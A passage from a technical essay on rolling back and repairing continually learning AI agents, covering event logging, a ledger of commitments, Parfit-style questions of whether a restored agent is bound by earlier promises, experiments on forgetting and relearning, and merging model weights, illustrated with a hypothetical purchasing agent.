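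Replaying the log works only if it contains every event whose outcome could have been different, and if the process behaves identically between those events. Elnozahy and colleagues call this the piecewise deterministic assumption. If the log lacks even one such event, the process may behave differently during replay. Any message it sent after that event becomes an orphan message, which the receiver has but the sender may never send again.

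Pessimistic logging records an event before it can affect anyone else, so orphans never arise. Optimistic logging records it a little later, which is faster in normal use but can leave orphans if a failure happens before the write. In causal logging, each message carries the records it depends on, so the processes that survive a failure can guide the recovery of the one that failed. A supplier's signed copy of a contract can help a restored agent in a similar way, since the agent can ask to see it.

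Lowell and colleagues illustrate the danger of an unrecorded event with a program that flips a coin and displays the result. It displays heads, fails, returns to its earlier state, flips again and displays tails. Either result alone would be correct, but a correct run would never display both. An agent built on a language model makes many such random choices, because the model normally picks each word or part of a word at random from a set of weighted options. The purchasing agent might order the oak from one sawmill on Tuesday, then from another after a rollback.

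Turning off the random choice does not fully solve this. Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) describes a test in which a large open model answered the same request 1,000 times, always choosing the most likely next token (word fragment). It produced 80 different answers. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens, after which 992 continued with "Queens, New York" and eight with "New York City". The cause was the changing load on the server, which processes several requests together. The number of requests affects the order in which the server adds numbers, and that order affects the rounding. With software that kept the order fixed, all 1,000 responses were the same. In a separate speed test on a smaller model, the fastest version of this software took 42 seconds, compared with 26 for the standard software.

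Exact replay is therefore possible for a language model, but it has drawbacks. An agent can also record what it wrote and did, then read the record instead of deciding again. Exact replay is harder for an agent whose weights change, because the log must also contain every training example, their order, and each random choice made during training.

Even perfect replay would not help the purchasing agent much, since it would reinstall the upgrade and bring back the fault. *Undo for Operators* (Brown and Patterson, 2003) describes an e-mail system that avoids this by recording what users intended rather than what the software did with their requests. After a mistake, the operator returns the whole system to an earlier state, repairs it and replays the users' requests on the repaired version. A message that a filter wrongly deleted the first time is then delivered.

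A repair is meant to change some of a system's results. Brown and Patterson's system checks for differences only in results that people outside it have already seen. When it finds one, it usually leaves a message in the user's mailbox that explains the change and apologises. It also does not deliver a message late if the sender has already received a final failure notice, because the sender may have acted on that notice. To reduce such cases, it delays the final notice, typically by four hours, to give the operator time to fix the problem.

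The purchasing agent could similarly make its orders provisional for a while, but its faults take much longer to find. With an average detection delay of 100 hours and the exponential distribution used earlier, a four-hour wait would catch only about 4% of the orders it places while an undiscovered fault affects its judgement, and a 24-hour wait about 21%. The rest would become firm before anyone noticed the fault.

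### A ledger of commitments

The agent therefore needs to record its commitments outside the recovery boundary, so that a rollback doesn't change the record. Each entry would name the other party and state what the agent promised, when it is due and how much the agent has already done. The agent would write the entry before making the promise, following the rule for cash machines, and a restored version would read the record before doing anything else.

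An agent that pays before recording the payment may pay twice, while one that records it first may wrongly treat an unmade payment as complete. *Safe to Resume?* (2026) therefore recommends support from outside the agent, such as lasting records of its effects or services that recognise repeated requests. Repeated requests are difficult to recognise when the agent words them differently, and *ACRFence* (Zheng, Yang and colleagues, 2026) traces duplicate payments by restored language-model agents to this problem. A ledger entry should therefore include the original request's reference number. Only 27 of the 435 works reviewed in *Always-On Agents* (2026) provide any mechanism for dealing with rollback.

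Once the restored version knows about a promise, it can keep it, renegotiate it or refuse to keep it. Suppose one of the two agreements commits the furniture maker to buying a large order of oak, on delivery terms that cost it $2,000 more than the agent would have accepted had its judgement been sound. Those terms save the sawmill only $500, and the sawmill has already spent $5,000 cutting the oak to sizes no other customer wants.

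| Response | Result for the furniture maker | Result for the sawmill |
|---|---|---|
| Honour the agreement | Loses $2,000 through the poor terms | Loses nothing |
| Pay $1,000 for normal terms | Loses $1,000, plus the time spent | Gains $500, less the time spent |
| Repudiate and compensate | Pays at least $5,000 | Loses little if the payment is full |
| Repudiate without compensation | Loses trust and risks a legal claim | Loses $5,000 and its profit |

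Honouring the agreement is the safest choice when the restored version knows little, because the agent needs only the ledger and not the reasoning behind the promise. This can still go wrong if the parties agreed on details that nobody wrote down. Renegotiating is cheaper here because the terms cost one side more than they benefit the other. If the talks are short, any payment between $500 and $2,000 leaves both sides better off. But the agent has to negotiate without remembering the first negotiation, and a sawmill that realises this could misreport what the agent said. The ledger should therefore also hold copies of the correspondence.

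Repudiating the agreement saves the furniture maker $2,000 and wastes $5,000 of the sawmill's work. It makes sense only if carrying out the agreement would do even more harm, for example because the faulty agent had promised something dangerous or illegal. Suppliers who hear of it may also ask for deposits on later deals. An agent without a ledger cannot weigh these consequences and may repudiate an agreement by accident.

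### Whether the restored version is bound

The restored version has a practical reason to keep the promise, since breaking it would have serious consequences. It is less clear whether the restored version is also obligated to keep it, because it is not the version that made the promise. Philosophers have discussed a similar question about people who change over time.

In *Later selves and moral principles*, Parfit (1973) defended the view that a person's identity over time consists only in continuities of body and mind. The mental links include memories of past experiences, intentions later carried out and lasting character traits. He called the strength of these links connectedness. For cases where the links to the time of a promise have become very weak, he asked, "Does a later self start with a clean slate?" He thought his view made it more plausible to answer yes, but did not require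 that answer.

Parfit's best-known example, which he retold in *Reasons and Persons* (1984), is a young nineteenth-century Russian who will inherit large estates. The young man is a socialist and wants to give the land to the peasants, but he fears that his ideals will fade. He signs a document that will give the land away automatically and that he can revoke only with his wife's consent. He then asks her to promise to refuse if he ever wants to revoke it, and to regard the man who asks as a corrupted later self. In middle age he asks for her consent. Parfit argues that his wife may reasonably think he cannot release her from her promise, because she made it to the young man, who in a sense no longer exists.

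In that story an earlier self binds a later one, whereas in a rollback the later version makes the promise and an earlier version is bound by it. The story also treats the self who is bound as the corrupted one, while the furniture maker regards the version that signed as the damaged one.

Parfit noticed that a person can ask for a promise that covers all of his later selves, and it will then survive any change in him. Someone making a promise cannot so easily bind his later selves, because of the objection that "I can bind or commit only my present self". The objection is even stronger after a rollback. The middle-aged Russian developed out of the young man, but the restored purchasing agent did not develop out of the version that signed. Both came from the same Sunday copy and then diverged. The restored agent has no memory of signing and never formed an intention to keep the promise. It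 does share the signer's older memories and much of its character, so a follower of Parfit could say that it is weakly bound, or not bound at all.

Beck (1989), in *Parfit and the Russians*, replied that the example is inconsistent. If one self cannot bind another, the young man had no right to sign away land that his later self would inherit. Beck also pointed out that a man who stops being a socialist keeps many of his memories and other traits, so he may keep some of his right to release his wife. His most damaging objection is that on Parfit's view nobody can sincerely make a long-term promise, because the self who makes it cannot commit the self who will have to keep it. If an operator can restore an agent at any time, even the agent's promise about next Friday's delivery would be long-term in this sense, and no supplier would have reason to trust the agent.

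There is also a risk of abuse. Parfit considered the worry that people could escape their commitments by claiming to have become someone new. He answered that such claims can be insincere and that others may know it, as when a man says that only his past self robbed the bank this morning. This answer is weaker for software, because restoring an old copy really does remove the agent's links to the promise. If obligation depended on those links, an operator could escape a contract by restoring an old copy, and could cancel more of the agent's debts by choosing an older one.

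The obligation can instead belong to a party that continues whatever happens to anyone's mind. If the agent signed on behalf of the furniture maker, the furniture maker owes the sawmill payment whichever version of the agent is running, as it would if a human buyer had signed and then left the company. Courts have traditionally treated people similarly, according to Matsumura's *Binding Future Selves*. When courts enforce an agreement, they regard the person who made it as the same person, even after a change of mind. They have made exceptions for certain agreements between intimates, on the ground that the later self deserves protection from the earlier self's choices.

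Parfit's own work gives this view some support. He thought his theory of identity threatened commitment less than it threatened deserved punishment, perhaps because promising is a convention. He also remarked that if people can inherit their parents' commitments, later selves can inherit commitments too. The Russian's legal document also works by convention, since it transfers the land whatever the middle-aged man remembers or believes.

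The convention burdens whoever has to keep the promise. Bagchi (2018), in *Contract and the Problem of Fickle People*, argues that because people continually revise their values, binding commitments make them carry out old plans at the expense of newer ones. After a rollback, the agent has to carry out a plan it never had. That is a reason to allow renegotiation, but a poor reason to make the sawmill bear the loss from a fault it could not see.

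For the supply agreements, the institutional view is the better guide because it identifies who owes what and doesn't reward an operator for erasing an agent's memory. It is less useful when no company or person backs the agent's commitments. Suppose the abandoned version privately assured a mill manager that it would not repeat a rumour about layoffs. The restored version hardly deserves blame if it repeats the rumour before learning of the assurance. Once it has read the ledger, however, it knows about the assurance, and the manager is still relying on it. That seems a good enough reason to keep quiet, whether or not the two versions count as the same agent.

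### How this cost grows

Commitments add a separate term to the earlier calculation. If the fixed cost F, the hourly value of learning v and the copy's age a are as before, and K is the cost of dealing with everything the agent has promised or done since the copy was made, then

loss from restoring = F + v·a + K

The term K is the sum of the costs of the agent's commitments. Time affects K only through the number of commitments the agent has made and how serious they have become. If the agent makes commitments at a steady rate, K will rise roughly in line with a. But an agent that signs nothing for a month adds nothing to K, and it can add a great deal in one busy afternoon. A commitment can also become more serious without further action by the agent. The oak order was easy to cancel on Tuesday at noon, harder once the sawmill had booked a lorry, and harder still once it had cut the wood.

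Signed agreements also reduce the losses a rollback can prevent. Left alone, the fault would cost the furniture maker $6,000 in poor delivery terms. If the two agreements account for $2,000 each, that $4,000 is owed whatever the agent does, and restoring can prevent only the remaining $2,000. Because this is less than the $3,000 price of retraining, restoring is now worthwhile only if it costs less than $2,000. With F at $600 and v at $10, the oldest copy worth restoring falls from 240 hours to 140. If it also costs $300 per agreement to check the correspondence and brief the restored version, the limit falls to 80 hours, which is less than the average age of the copy the agent would need.

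Completed actions also matter after a rollback, because a restored version that does not know it has paid an invoice may pay it again. A good ledger makes this easy to prevent and makes most other promises and past actions easier to handle, but it does not reduce the number of people relying on the agent.

A recent copy can therefore be more expensive to restore than an old one. If the agent spends three weeks reading contracts and signs nothing, restoring a copy from the start of that period costs $5,640, nearly all of it in lost learning. If it instead signs twenty agreements in one day, and each costs $300 to sort out afterwards, restoring the previous day's copy costs $6,840.

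## Experiments on lost knowledge and the cost of relearning it

The calculations so far used invented figures for the value of an hour's learning and the speed of relearning. Experiments on real systems give some idea of both by measuring how much worse an older version performs than its replacement and how quickly it catches up.

### How far behind an older version is

Suppose an agent learns in K stages and its operator saves a copy after each one. Let R(i, j) be the score of copy i on a test of the material from stage j. Returning from the latest copy to copy i then costs, on that material,

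loss = R(K, j) − R(i, j)

The loss is positive for material the agent has learned since copy i and negative for material it has forgotten since. *When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* (2026) fills in such a table of scores for eight ways of updating a language model. Its measure of forgetting, backward transfer, is the average of R(K, j) − R(j, j) over every stage but the last. A negative value means that, on average, the older copies scored higher than the final copy on the material they had just learned.

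All eight methods started from the open model Qwen3-8B. Two rewrite the text that guides the model, four train its weights, and two compress new material into a small add-on or a temporary adjustment of the weights. To test whether the model could keep up with changing facts, the researchers used copies of Wikipedia from 20 November 2025, 1 December 2025, 1 January 2026 and 1 February 2026. For each interval between copies, they trained the model on 500 facts that had changed, then tested it on 50 other changed facts and 50 facts that had stayed the same throughout.

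The updates at first seemed to do serious damage to the model's knowledge of unchanged facts. Its score on these facts fell from about 0.30 to 0.15 under SDFT, a method that trains the model while pulling its answers towards those of its previous version. With GEPA, which rewrites the model's instructions, the model learned more of the changed facts than with any other method, but its score on unchanged facts fell from 0.32 to 0.26. An operator with these results might have restored the November version.

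Results in the paper's appendix weaken this finding. Many of the differences between the Wikipedia copies were reformatted names or reordered lists, and the scoring gave a nearly correct answer no more credit than a wrong one. The researchers filtered out such changes, rewrote the questions and gave partial credit. SDFT's score on unchanged facts then stayed level, but neither it nor ordinary training learned any of the changed facts. The two best methods, which both learn from the model's own scored answers, reached about 0.22 on the last set of changed facts, compared with 0.17 for the model before any updates. Restoring the November version would therefore have lowered the score on recent facts by about five points at most. Each stage had only about 16 training updates, so the loss may be small as much because the model was trained so little as because its facts went out of date slowly.

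In a second test, the model trained on companies' annual reports from 2015 to 2020, in order, to predict from each report whether the company's share price would rise over the next 30 days. GRPO, one of the two methods that had done best on changed facts, made the model worse than its untrained version on both past and future years. SDFT's accuracy on future years rose from near chance to about 0.62. But each year's test had only 50 reports, and fewer future years were left to test as training went on.

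Benchmarks for agents that learn over long periods do not always measure what an agent would lose in a rollback. *Continual Learning Exam* (2026) tests agents on 120 professional tasks, each with five linked levels, and lets them keep their memory and skills throughout. The best system passed 47.7% of the levels. The main reported gain, 5.3 percentage points, is the difference between agents that got feedback and a second try and agents that got neither, so it does not measure how agents would perform with an earlier version of their memory.

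### Small and large losses

Grynets, Babenko and colleagues (2026), in *Does a Self-Learning Migration Agent Learn?*, studied an agent that rewrites Oracle database code for PostgreSQL. The agent stored experiences and adjusted its choice of strategy while its weights stayed fixed. After each of seven batches of practice, the researchers froze a copy and scored it on the same 367 test items. The score, called reference conformity, measures how closely the output matches a related example from the PostgreSQL documentation, not whether the code works.

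Conformity rose from 0.141 at the first checkpoint to 0.155. When the researchers weighted groups of related items equally, the gain was 0.012 (95% interval 0.004 to 0.022), so restoring the first checkpoint would have lowered conformity by about one point out of a hundred.

Even this gain came largely from a flaw in the test. For 72% of the test items, the reference example was also the reference for a training item. At the last checkpoint, the agent saw a single stored experience as its only positive example for 97% of the items. On a new split without shared references, the agent's score rose by 0.005 after seven batches of experience, with an interval from −0.003 to 0.017. On the original test, a simple program that copied the reference from the most similar training item scored 0.222, higher than any version of the agent. A rising learning curve is therefore weak evidence that an early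 copy lacks anything useful.

The same paper reports a much larger improvement in a different migration agent. The researchers judged this agent by running its code and comparing the results with Oracle's. They tested each proposed fix on the full set of programs and kept it only if it had the intended effect. In about four weeks, the number of demonstrably correct programs rose from 98 of 216 (45%) to 167 of 224 (75%). Restoring the agent from four weeks earlier would have lowered the share of correct programs by about 30 percentage points, far more than the variation between identical runs, which was about 10 programs. Much of the rise came from repairs to the software around the model, so an operator who restored the old prompts but kept the repaired software would have lost less.

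Losses also vary within a single agent. In *ESCROW*, Shu, Dan and colleagues (2026) describe an agent at BMO Financial Group that audits the documents in mortgage applications. The agent follows written procedures, which the company calls skills, and the ESCROW system revises them in response to reviewers' corrections. The table gives the share of 210 unseen cases, 70 of each kind, that the agent solved in at least one of three attempts.

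| Kind of case | Original skills | Revised skills | Loss from restoring the original |
|---|---|---|---|
| Routine | 0.657 | 0.857 | 0.200 |
| Prone to answers the documents don't support | 0.043 | 0.914 | 0.871 |
| Edge cases the policies don't spell out | 0.000 | 0.629 | 0.629 |
| All | 0.233 | 0.800 | 0.567 |

The revisions helped most where the original skills had failed almost completely. An operator who tested the old version only on routine cases would see about a third of the overall loss.

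A rollback can remove a skill entirely if the agent learned it from nothing. In one test in *When Does Continual Learning Require Learning*, agents attempted chains of linked tasks in a copy of Gmail, such as creating a label, renaming it and applying it to a message. An 8-billion-parameter model completed no three-step chains before training and 40% after training on a stronger agent's successful attempts. A 32-billion-parameter model with fixed weights improved from 32.4% to 46.5% by keeping a written playbook. Restoring the smaller model's old weights would have returned it to zero, while deleting the larger model's playbook would have lowered its score by 14 points.

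### Later versions that have forgotten something

Shu and colleagues also tested what happens when an agent revises its skills repeatedly. They replayed four successive 15-day periods of feedback from the mortgage system, with 210 cases in each, twice from the same starting skills. In one run, ESCROW kept the cases it had already resolved and checked each revision against a sample of them, while in the other it discarded its resolved cases.

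Over the four rounds, success on all the cases seen so far fell from 0.857 to 0.70 in the run that did not keep old cases and stayed near 0.84 in the run that did. The set of past cases grew each round, so the fall partly reflects a different mix of cases. The gap between the two runs in the last round, 0.138 (interval 0.10 to 0.18), is a better measure of forgetting. On unseen cases, the run that kept old cases finished only 0.033 ahead, a difference that could be due to chance.

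Both runs learned each round's new cases about equally well. An operator who watched only recent work would have noticed nothing wrong, so this kind of forgetting can go undetected for a long time. Returning to the first-round skills might have recovered some of the forgotten cases.

When a system tests each change right after making it, a rollback can lose almost no knowledge. *Pioneer Agent* (Atreja, White and colleagues, 2026) presents a system from Fastino Labs that retrains small models on their logged mistakes. One of these models sorted customer requests into 30 categories and got 453 of 2,999 wrong. After retraining on 1,254 examples, it got 450 of those 453 right, or 99.3%. The system then added 17 examples to fix two of the remaining mistakes, but the score fell to 98.5%, with about four more requests wrong. The system restored the previous version, losing only what the model had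 learned from those 17 examples.

The 99.3% figure covers only the model's earlier mistakes, and the training material included corrected versions of them. The model also still got 197 of 198 previously correct requests right, which is a better sign that the retraining worked.

Updated facts can also slip back without any rollback. Nguyen, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *Conflict-Resolving and Sharpness-Aware Minimization for Generalized Knowledge Editing with Multiple Updates*, measure how strongly a model prefers a new answer to an outdated one by the margin

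m = log p(new answer) − log p(old answer)

where p is the probability the model gives to each answer. Before the update m is negative, and successful training raises it to some positive value γ. If later training changes the weights by Δ, the new answer is certain to stay ahead as long as

γ > −∇m · Δ + (κ/2)‖Δ‖²

The first term on the right measures how far the later training pushes directly against the new fact. The second grows with the size of the change in the weights and with κ, a limit on how sharply the margin can curve as the weights change. Later training can therefore easily erase a fact that the model has barely learned, with a small γ. When the researchers revised the same facts repeatedly, the model still forgot 27.46% of unrelated knowledge under their method, which raises γ and lowers κ, compared with 46.13% under a rival method.

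The formula also implies that a restored version differs from an untrained agent, because it starts with a negative margin for every fact that has changed since the copy was made. The purchasing agent would have to unlearn the database's old interface while learning the new one, and if it learned the new one only weakly, later training could make it revert to the old one.

### Relearning from a log

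Atreja and colleagues describe a full procedure for retraining a model on records of its own work:

1. Sort the logged cases into successes and failures, and attach a corrected answer to each failure.
2. Group the failures by cause, and set aside those that training cannot fix, such as badly written instructions.
3. Test the running model on new examples of each suspected weakness, to check that the weakness is real.
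4. Build a training set from corrected examples (40–60%), similar-looking cases with a different right answer (25–35%) and examples from the model's previous training (10–20%).
5. Train from the original base model, instead of continuing from the latest version.
6. Accept the new version only if it scores at least 96% on the old failures and breaks no more than two cases that used to work.

With the fifth step, a dataset can serve as a backup. If every version starts from the same base model, the training data determine how it behaves, so an operator can restore an earlier version by retraining on an earlier dataset. The operator can also delete the examples that caused a fault, keep the good ones that came later and retrain. The purchasing agent could then keep what it has learned about timber, but only if someone can identify the examples to delete. The method also relies heavily on the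 replayed sample, because a model that starts from the base again has to relearn everything else its predecessor knew from a fraction of the earlier training data. The experiment with the request-sorting model did not test this, because that model was a base model with no earlier training on the task to replay.

Retraining on an unfiltered log can make a model less accurate. In a test with school mathematics problems, Atreja and colleagues simulated three waves of logs in which 15%, 25% and 40% of the examples were misleading, some because they contained false premises and others because they came with wrong corrections. Retraining on all the examples cut accuracy from 71.6% to 62.6% after the first wave. The Pioneer system filtered the logs, and its accuracy rose from 75.9% to 81.2% over the three waves. However, its score could not have fallen, because it kept the previous version whenever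 a new one did worse.

In a separate comparison, the researchers gave every logged example a correct answer. Training on the whole log still gave a score of only 64.4%, while training on clean examples alone gave 71.2% and training on the system's own selection gave 72.2%. With 572 test questions, the one-point difference between the last two is too small to mean much. Most of the improvement came from leaving out suspect material.

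Replaying a little old material during new training can prevent much of the forgetting. In *Fine Until Fine-Tuned*, Sheikh (2026) trained two copies of a 9-billion-parameter model on solutions to mathematics problems. One copy saw 579 solutions about eight times each, and the other saw 4,480 solutions once. Both then solved about 95% of the test problems. After 60 training updates on everyday instructions, the copy trained on repeated solutions had lost 13.1 points more than the other. The extra loss was only 1.1 points when two of the 32 examples in each update, about 120 in all, came from its original solutions. Sheikh tested replay only in this fairly gentle stage, and harsher training without replay did far more damage.

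Much larger training runs also benefit from replay. *TiC-LM* (Li, Armandpour and colleagues, 2025) trained language models on 114 monthly collections of web pages in date order. When a fixed share of older pages was mixed in, continuing to train the previous version worked about as well as retraining from scratch and needed 2.6 times less computation. Replay was crucial for general web text but mattered less for some specialised subjects.

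### How fast a version recovers

Some losses can be reversed with very little training. After one of the harsher stages, Sheikh's model with repeated solutions solved 59.3% of the problems. A single update on worked solutions to new problems raised this to 84.7%. Five updates, with 160 examples in total, closed 98% of the gap to the other copy. Twenty updates on ordinary chat answers that showed step-by-step reasoning but contained almost no mathematics worked just as well. The later training had evidently suppressed the model's step-by-step reasoning but left its mathematical knowledge in place.

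Relearning took only five updates, compared with 140 in the original training, but this doesn't show that r in the catch-up formula is high. The 140 updates had taught the model nothing new, since the base model could already solve about 95% of the problems. Sheikh also used a training method that adjusts a small set of added numbers and leaves the original weights unchanged, so the old ability was still there to recover. A skill that the base model lacked was much more fragile. Sheikh taught the model to multiply five-digit numbers in base 7 within a strict length limit, and the harsh stage wiped out that skill regardless of how the model had learned it.

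This difference favours repairing the current version over rolling back. If the purchasing agent's upgrade suppressed its ability to read handwritten delivery notes, brief practice might revive it. The three-week-old copy never learned to forecast timber orders, so it would have to learn that from the beginning. However, the evidence for quick revival comes mainly from one study of mathematical reasoning, and impaired judgement may be harder to restore.

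Computing time is a minor obstacle to relearning when a good log exists. In the experiments by Atreja and colleagues, each training run took two to five minutes for the small classifiers and 10 to 30 minutes for language models with three or eight billion parameters. The whole request-sorting exercise took about an hour and cost an estimated $3.48. Two runs of the mathematics exercise took roughly 8 and 12 hours and cost $26 and $33. The system spent more effort diagnosing mistakes than on training.

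Knowledge stored as written notes can be recovered faster still. Grynets and colleagues added a missing rule to a store of 12 migration rules, and a search found it immediately, without any retraining. They then added seven corrections one at a time, and none displaced an earlier one. Finding the right rule became less certain as the store grew, and with 1,200 entries the margin between the right rule and the closest irrelevant one was 54% smaller than with 12. Most of those entries were artificial, so the exact figure may not carry over to real notes, but an agent that gets its notes back still has to find the relevant one.

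### When the older version is the better learner

An older version may know less and still be a better starting point for further learning. In *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning*, Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues (2024) trained neural networks on long series of tasks. Standard networks gradually became worse at learning new tasks, until they learned no better than a shallow network with far less capacity. This problem is separate from forgetting because it affects a network's ability to learn, regardless of what it remembers. The researchers prevented this decline by continually resetting a small fraction of the network's least-used units to random values.

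Ash and Adams (2020) found a related effect in *On Warm-Starting Neural Network Training*. Networks trained first on part of a dataset and then on all of it often did worse on new examples than networks trained from scratch on the full dataset, even though both fitted the training data about equally well.

More recent evidence comes from the copies that Sheikh saved during training on repeated solutions. The model solved 95.1% of the problems after about three passes and 95.4% after nearly eight. After the harsh round of training on everyday instructions, the earlier copy still solved 94.0%, while the later one solved only 59.3%. After a round that rewarded answers without reasoning, the figures were 92.8% and 22.5%. The scores at the end of the mathematics training would have given an operator no reason to prefer the earlier copy. In a larger model and in one from another family, however,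 the copy from the third pass was already fragile in one of the harsh tests.

Sheikh's result concerns how well a version keeps its skills while it learns something new, and Dohare and colleagues measured how well it learns the new material. Both matter for an agent that keeps learning after a rollback. But a copy from three weeks ago shares nearly all of its training history with the current version, so restoring it would help much only if the damage happened in those three weeks. Loss of plasticity is a better argument for keeping a much older copy, such as the version of the purchasing agent that the client first installed.

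### Using an old checkpoint without restoring it

An operator can also keep the current version in place and use the old one as a teacher. Sheikh's recovery experiment did this by repairing the damaged model with solutions from the base model, which the later training had not changed. The old version solves new problems, someone checks the answers, and the current version trains on the correct ones. This recovers the lost skill without giving up everything learned since.

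SDFT uses an old version of the model as a teacher in every update. In *When Does Continual Learning Require Learning*, the model learned to use software tools, then to answer financial questions, and then biology questions. SDFT was the only method that finished with all three scores at or above their starting levels. GEPA improved by almost 40% on the financial questions and then lost nearly all of that gain during the biology stage.

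An earlier version used as a teacher may also pass on outdated beliefs. SDFT failed to learn the changed Wikipedia facts, but this does not prove the point because ordinary training did no better. The purchasing agent's old copy could reasonably teach the current version how to judge delivery terms, but not how to connect to the stock database.

Old versions are also useful for diagnosis. Sheikh had the base model write solutions and measured how much less likely each trained model found them:

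B = average over tokens of [log p(base model) − log p(trained model)]

Here p is the probability that each model gives to the next token of the solution. For the model with repeated solutions, B was 0.111, meaning that it gave each token about 10% less probability on average. For the model that saw each solution once, B was close to zero. The measure therefore identified the fragile model before later training harmed it, when both models solved about 95% of the problems. It also gave a false positive for another model, whose B was three-quarters as high but which came through the harsh stages unharmed. A large difference from the old version is a reason to test further, but it does not prove that a model is fragile.

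ESCROW uses the skills from the start of each run as a fixed standard. It rejects a revision if success on any kind of case falls more than 5% below that standard. In one run it rejected four of nine candidates that had improved on an existing version overall but had become worse at one kind of case. If it compared each revision only with the one before, small declines could add up, and the minimum allowed success rate could fall to 0.95^t of its original level after t revisions, or about 60% after ten.

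The furniture maker could use its clean copy in the same way. It could give the three-week-old version and the current one the same recent contracts and compare the delivery terms each would accept. Their disagreements would help locate the fault and, once a person had checked them, would also provide examples for repairing the current version. The old copy would need no authority to sign anything or place orders. It could still be used this way long after it had become too old to restore, provided that what counts as good judgement about delivery terms had not changed.

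## Experiments on merging versions that have learned separately

The furniture maker can use the old copy's weights as well as its answers, by merging them with a later version's weights. This needs little or no new training and can work without an experience log. After a faulty upgrade, an operator might want to blend the clean copy with the faulty version that developed from it, add only the sound part of the later learning to the clean copy, or combine two versions that both kept learning after they split. Most experiments test the last of these, but an operator who has just rolled back would usually rather add the sound learning to the clean copy.

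### Blending the old version with the new one

Write θ_old for the weights of the clean copy and θ_new for those of the current version. Their difference, τ = θ_new − θ_old, is a task vector, which records everything that training did to the weights in between. A blend takes a fraction λ of that difference:

θ_blend = θ_old + λ(θ_new − θ_old)

Setting λ to 0 restores the old version, 1 keeps the new one and ½ gives their average. Now suppose that one part of the update, f, carries the fault and the rest, k, carries useful knowledge. Then τ = f + k, and

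θ_blend = θ_old + λf + λk

The blend scales the harmful and the useful changes by the same factor, λ, so no value of λ alters the proportion between them. With λ at 0.3, the purchasing agent would lose 70% of the change that damaged its judgement and 70% of the change that taught it to forecast timber orders.

A blend may still help, because behaviour does not have to change in proportion to the weights. Suppose the agent forecasts well once it has 60% of the update and accepts bad delivery terms only once it has 80%. Any λ between 0.6 and 0.8 would then give a usable agent. If it instead starts accepting bad terms at 40%, no value works. The operator can find out whether a usable value exists only by trying several, with a test that reliably detects the fault.

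There is some evidence that blending models recovers lost abilities. In *Merging Continual Pretraining Models for Domain-Specialized LLMs*, Ueda, Portet and colleagues (2025) took three public models that independent groups had made by further training Llama-3-8B, one each on financial text, mathematics and Japanese. They blended each model with the original Llama-3-8B and measured the blend's average score on 18 financial tasks.

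| Further training | Original model | After further training | Best blend | λ of best blend |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finance | 24.88 | 35.89 | 36.50 | 0.7 |
| Mathematics | 24.88 | 23.85 | 27.43 | 0.6 |
| Japanese | 24.88 | 25.29 | 26.00 | 0.8 |

The mathematics model scored lower than its ancestor, but the blend scored higher than both. Compared with the better parent on each task, it gained 1.8 points on average. The other two blends roughly matched the better parent by that measure. Ueda and colleagues tried nine values of λ and reported the best one on the same benchmark, which inflates small gains but probably doesn't explain the whole result for mathematics.

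These blends restored abilities that further training had weakened. If the upgrade weakened the purchasing agent's sound judgement about delivery terms in the same way, a blend is worth an afternoon of testing. The results are less useful if the upgrade taught the agent a new bad habit.

### Adding the sound learning to the clean copy

To separate f from k, the operator needs another measurement. Suppose the agent had saved a copy, θ_up, just after the upgrade and before it learned anything else. The upgrade is then θ_up − θ_old, and everything learned since is θ_new − θ_up. Adding the later learning to the clean copy gives

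θ_old + (θ_new − θ_up) = θ_new − (θ_up − θ_old)

The right-hand side is the current version with the upgrade's changes subtracted, so moving the good learning back to the clean copy and removing the fault from the current version are the same calculation. If a weight was 1.0 in the clean copy, was 1.4 after the upgrade and is 1.5 now, both methods set it to 1.1. Crisostomi (2026), in *Model Merging*, describes this kind of subtraction, called negation, as a way to suppress one behaviour, such as toxic language, while roughly preserving a model's other abilities.

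The purchasing agent has no copy from just after the upgrade. The earliest dates from the following Sunday, so it also contains six days of learning. If the operator uses that copy as θ_up, the calculation removes the first week's learning along with the upgrade and keeps only the last two weeks'. A copy that contains the fault can therefore be useful, and it makes sense to save one immediately after an upgrade as well as one immediately before.

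Subtracting the upgrade removes all of it, including the faster contract reading that was the reason for it. The agent also did its later learning on top of the damaged version. As with the experience log, some of that learning came from bad decisions, and some may work only with the weights that the upgrade changed. The result could keep traces of the fault or lose skills that the agent seemed to have learned separately.

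A more selective approach is to look for the individual weights that matter to the fault. Crisostomi describes a method that compares one task's update with the sum of all the others, weight by weight, and marks the weights where that task's contribution dominates. Its developers found that adding updates together mostly hides what a model learned about each task, without destroying it. An operator could mark the weights that the upgrade dominates and return only those to their old values. But this again requires the upgrade's task vector, and both methods come from work on tasks that researchers trained separately, so they may not separate three weeks of mixed experience as cleanly.

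Ueda and colleagues found indirect evidence that an update learned from one starting point can still work at a nearby one. Merging their finance and mathematics blends produced a model that scored 38.92, while the blends themselves scored 36.50 and 27.43. Each update had come from training on the original Llama model, and each remained useful after the other had changed the weights. The merged model solved a problem about changes in a company's investments that neither blend could solve. However, it added a needless adjustment to a percentage calculation and got it wrong, although the mathematics blend had got it right.

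This works only between versions with the same structure. *MergeBench* (He, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) reports that merging CodeLlama with Llama-2-Chat badly damages the result, even though both descend from Llama 2. It attributes such failures to differences in the models' architecture or in how they split text into tokens. If the purchasing agent's upgrade had changed its vocabulary or added layers, the subtraction might be meaningless or impossible. *MergeBench* also lists the reuse of earlier model versions among the open questions about merging.

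### Three ways to combine two branches

Suppose the furniture maker runs the restored version at one factory and a repaired copy of the abandoned version at another. A month later, it wants one agent with the experience of both. Each branch's task vector, τ_A or τ_B, is measured from the last copy they share.

The simplest method is to average the two sets of weights. This is the same as adding half of each update to the shared ancestor. Task arithmetic adds the updates together and multiplies the sum by a factor λ, which the operator tunes on test questions:

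θ_merged = θ_old + λ(τ_A + τ_B)

Both methods have trouble where the updates point in opposite directions, because the changes cancel. TIES, a method from 2023, tries to prevent this in three steps:

1. Trim each update by keeping only its largest changes and setting the others to zero.
2. For each weight, add up the remaining changes and note whether the total is positive or negative.
3. Average only the changes with that sign, and discard the others.

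The operator then adds the result to the ancestor, usually after multiplying it by another tuned factor. The table shows how much each method changes three weights. Task arithmetic uses a λ of 0.8, while TIES keeps the two largest changes in each update and uses a factor of 1.

| Weight | Update A | Update B | Averaging | Task arithmetic | TIES |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +0.8 | +0.4 | +0.6 | +0.96 | +0.6 |
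| 2 | +0.6 | −0.5 | +0.05 | +0.08 | +0.6 |
| 3 | +0.1 | −0.2 | −0.05 | −0.08 | 0 |

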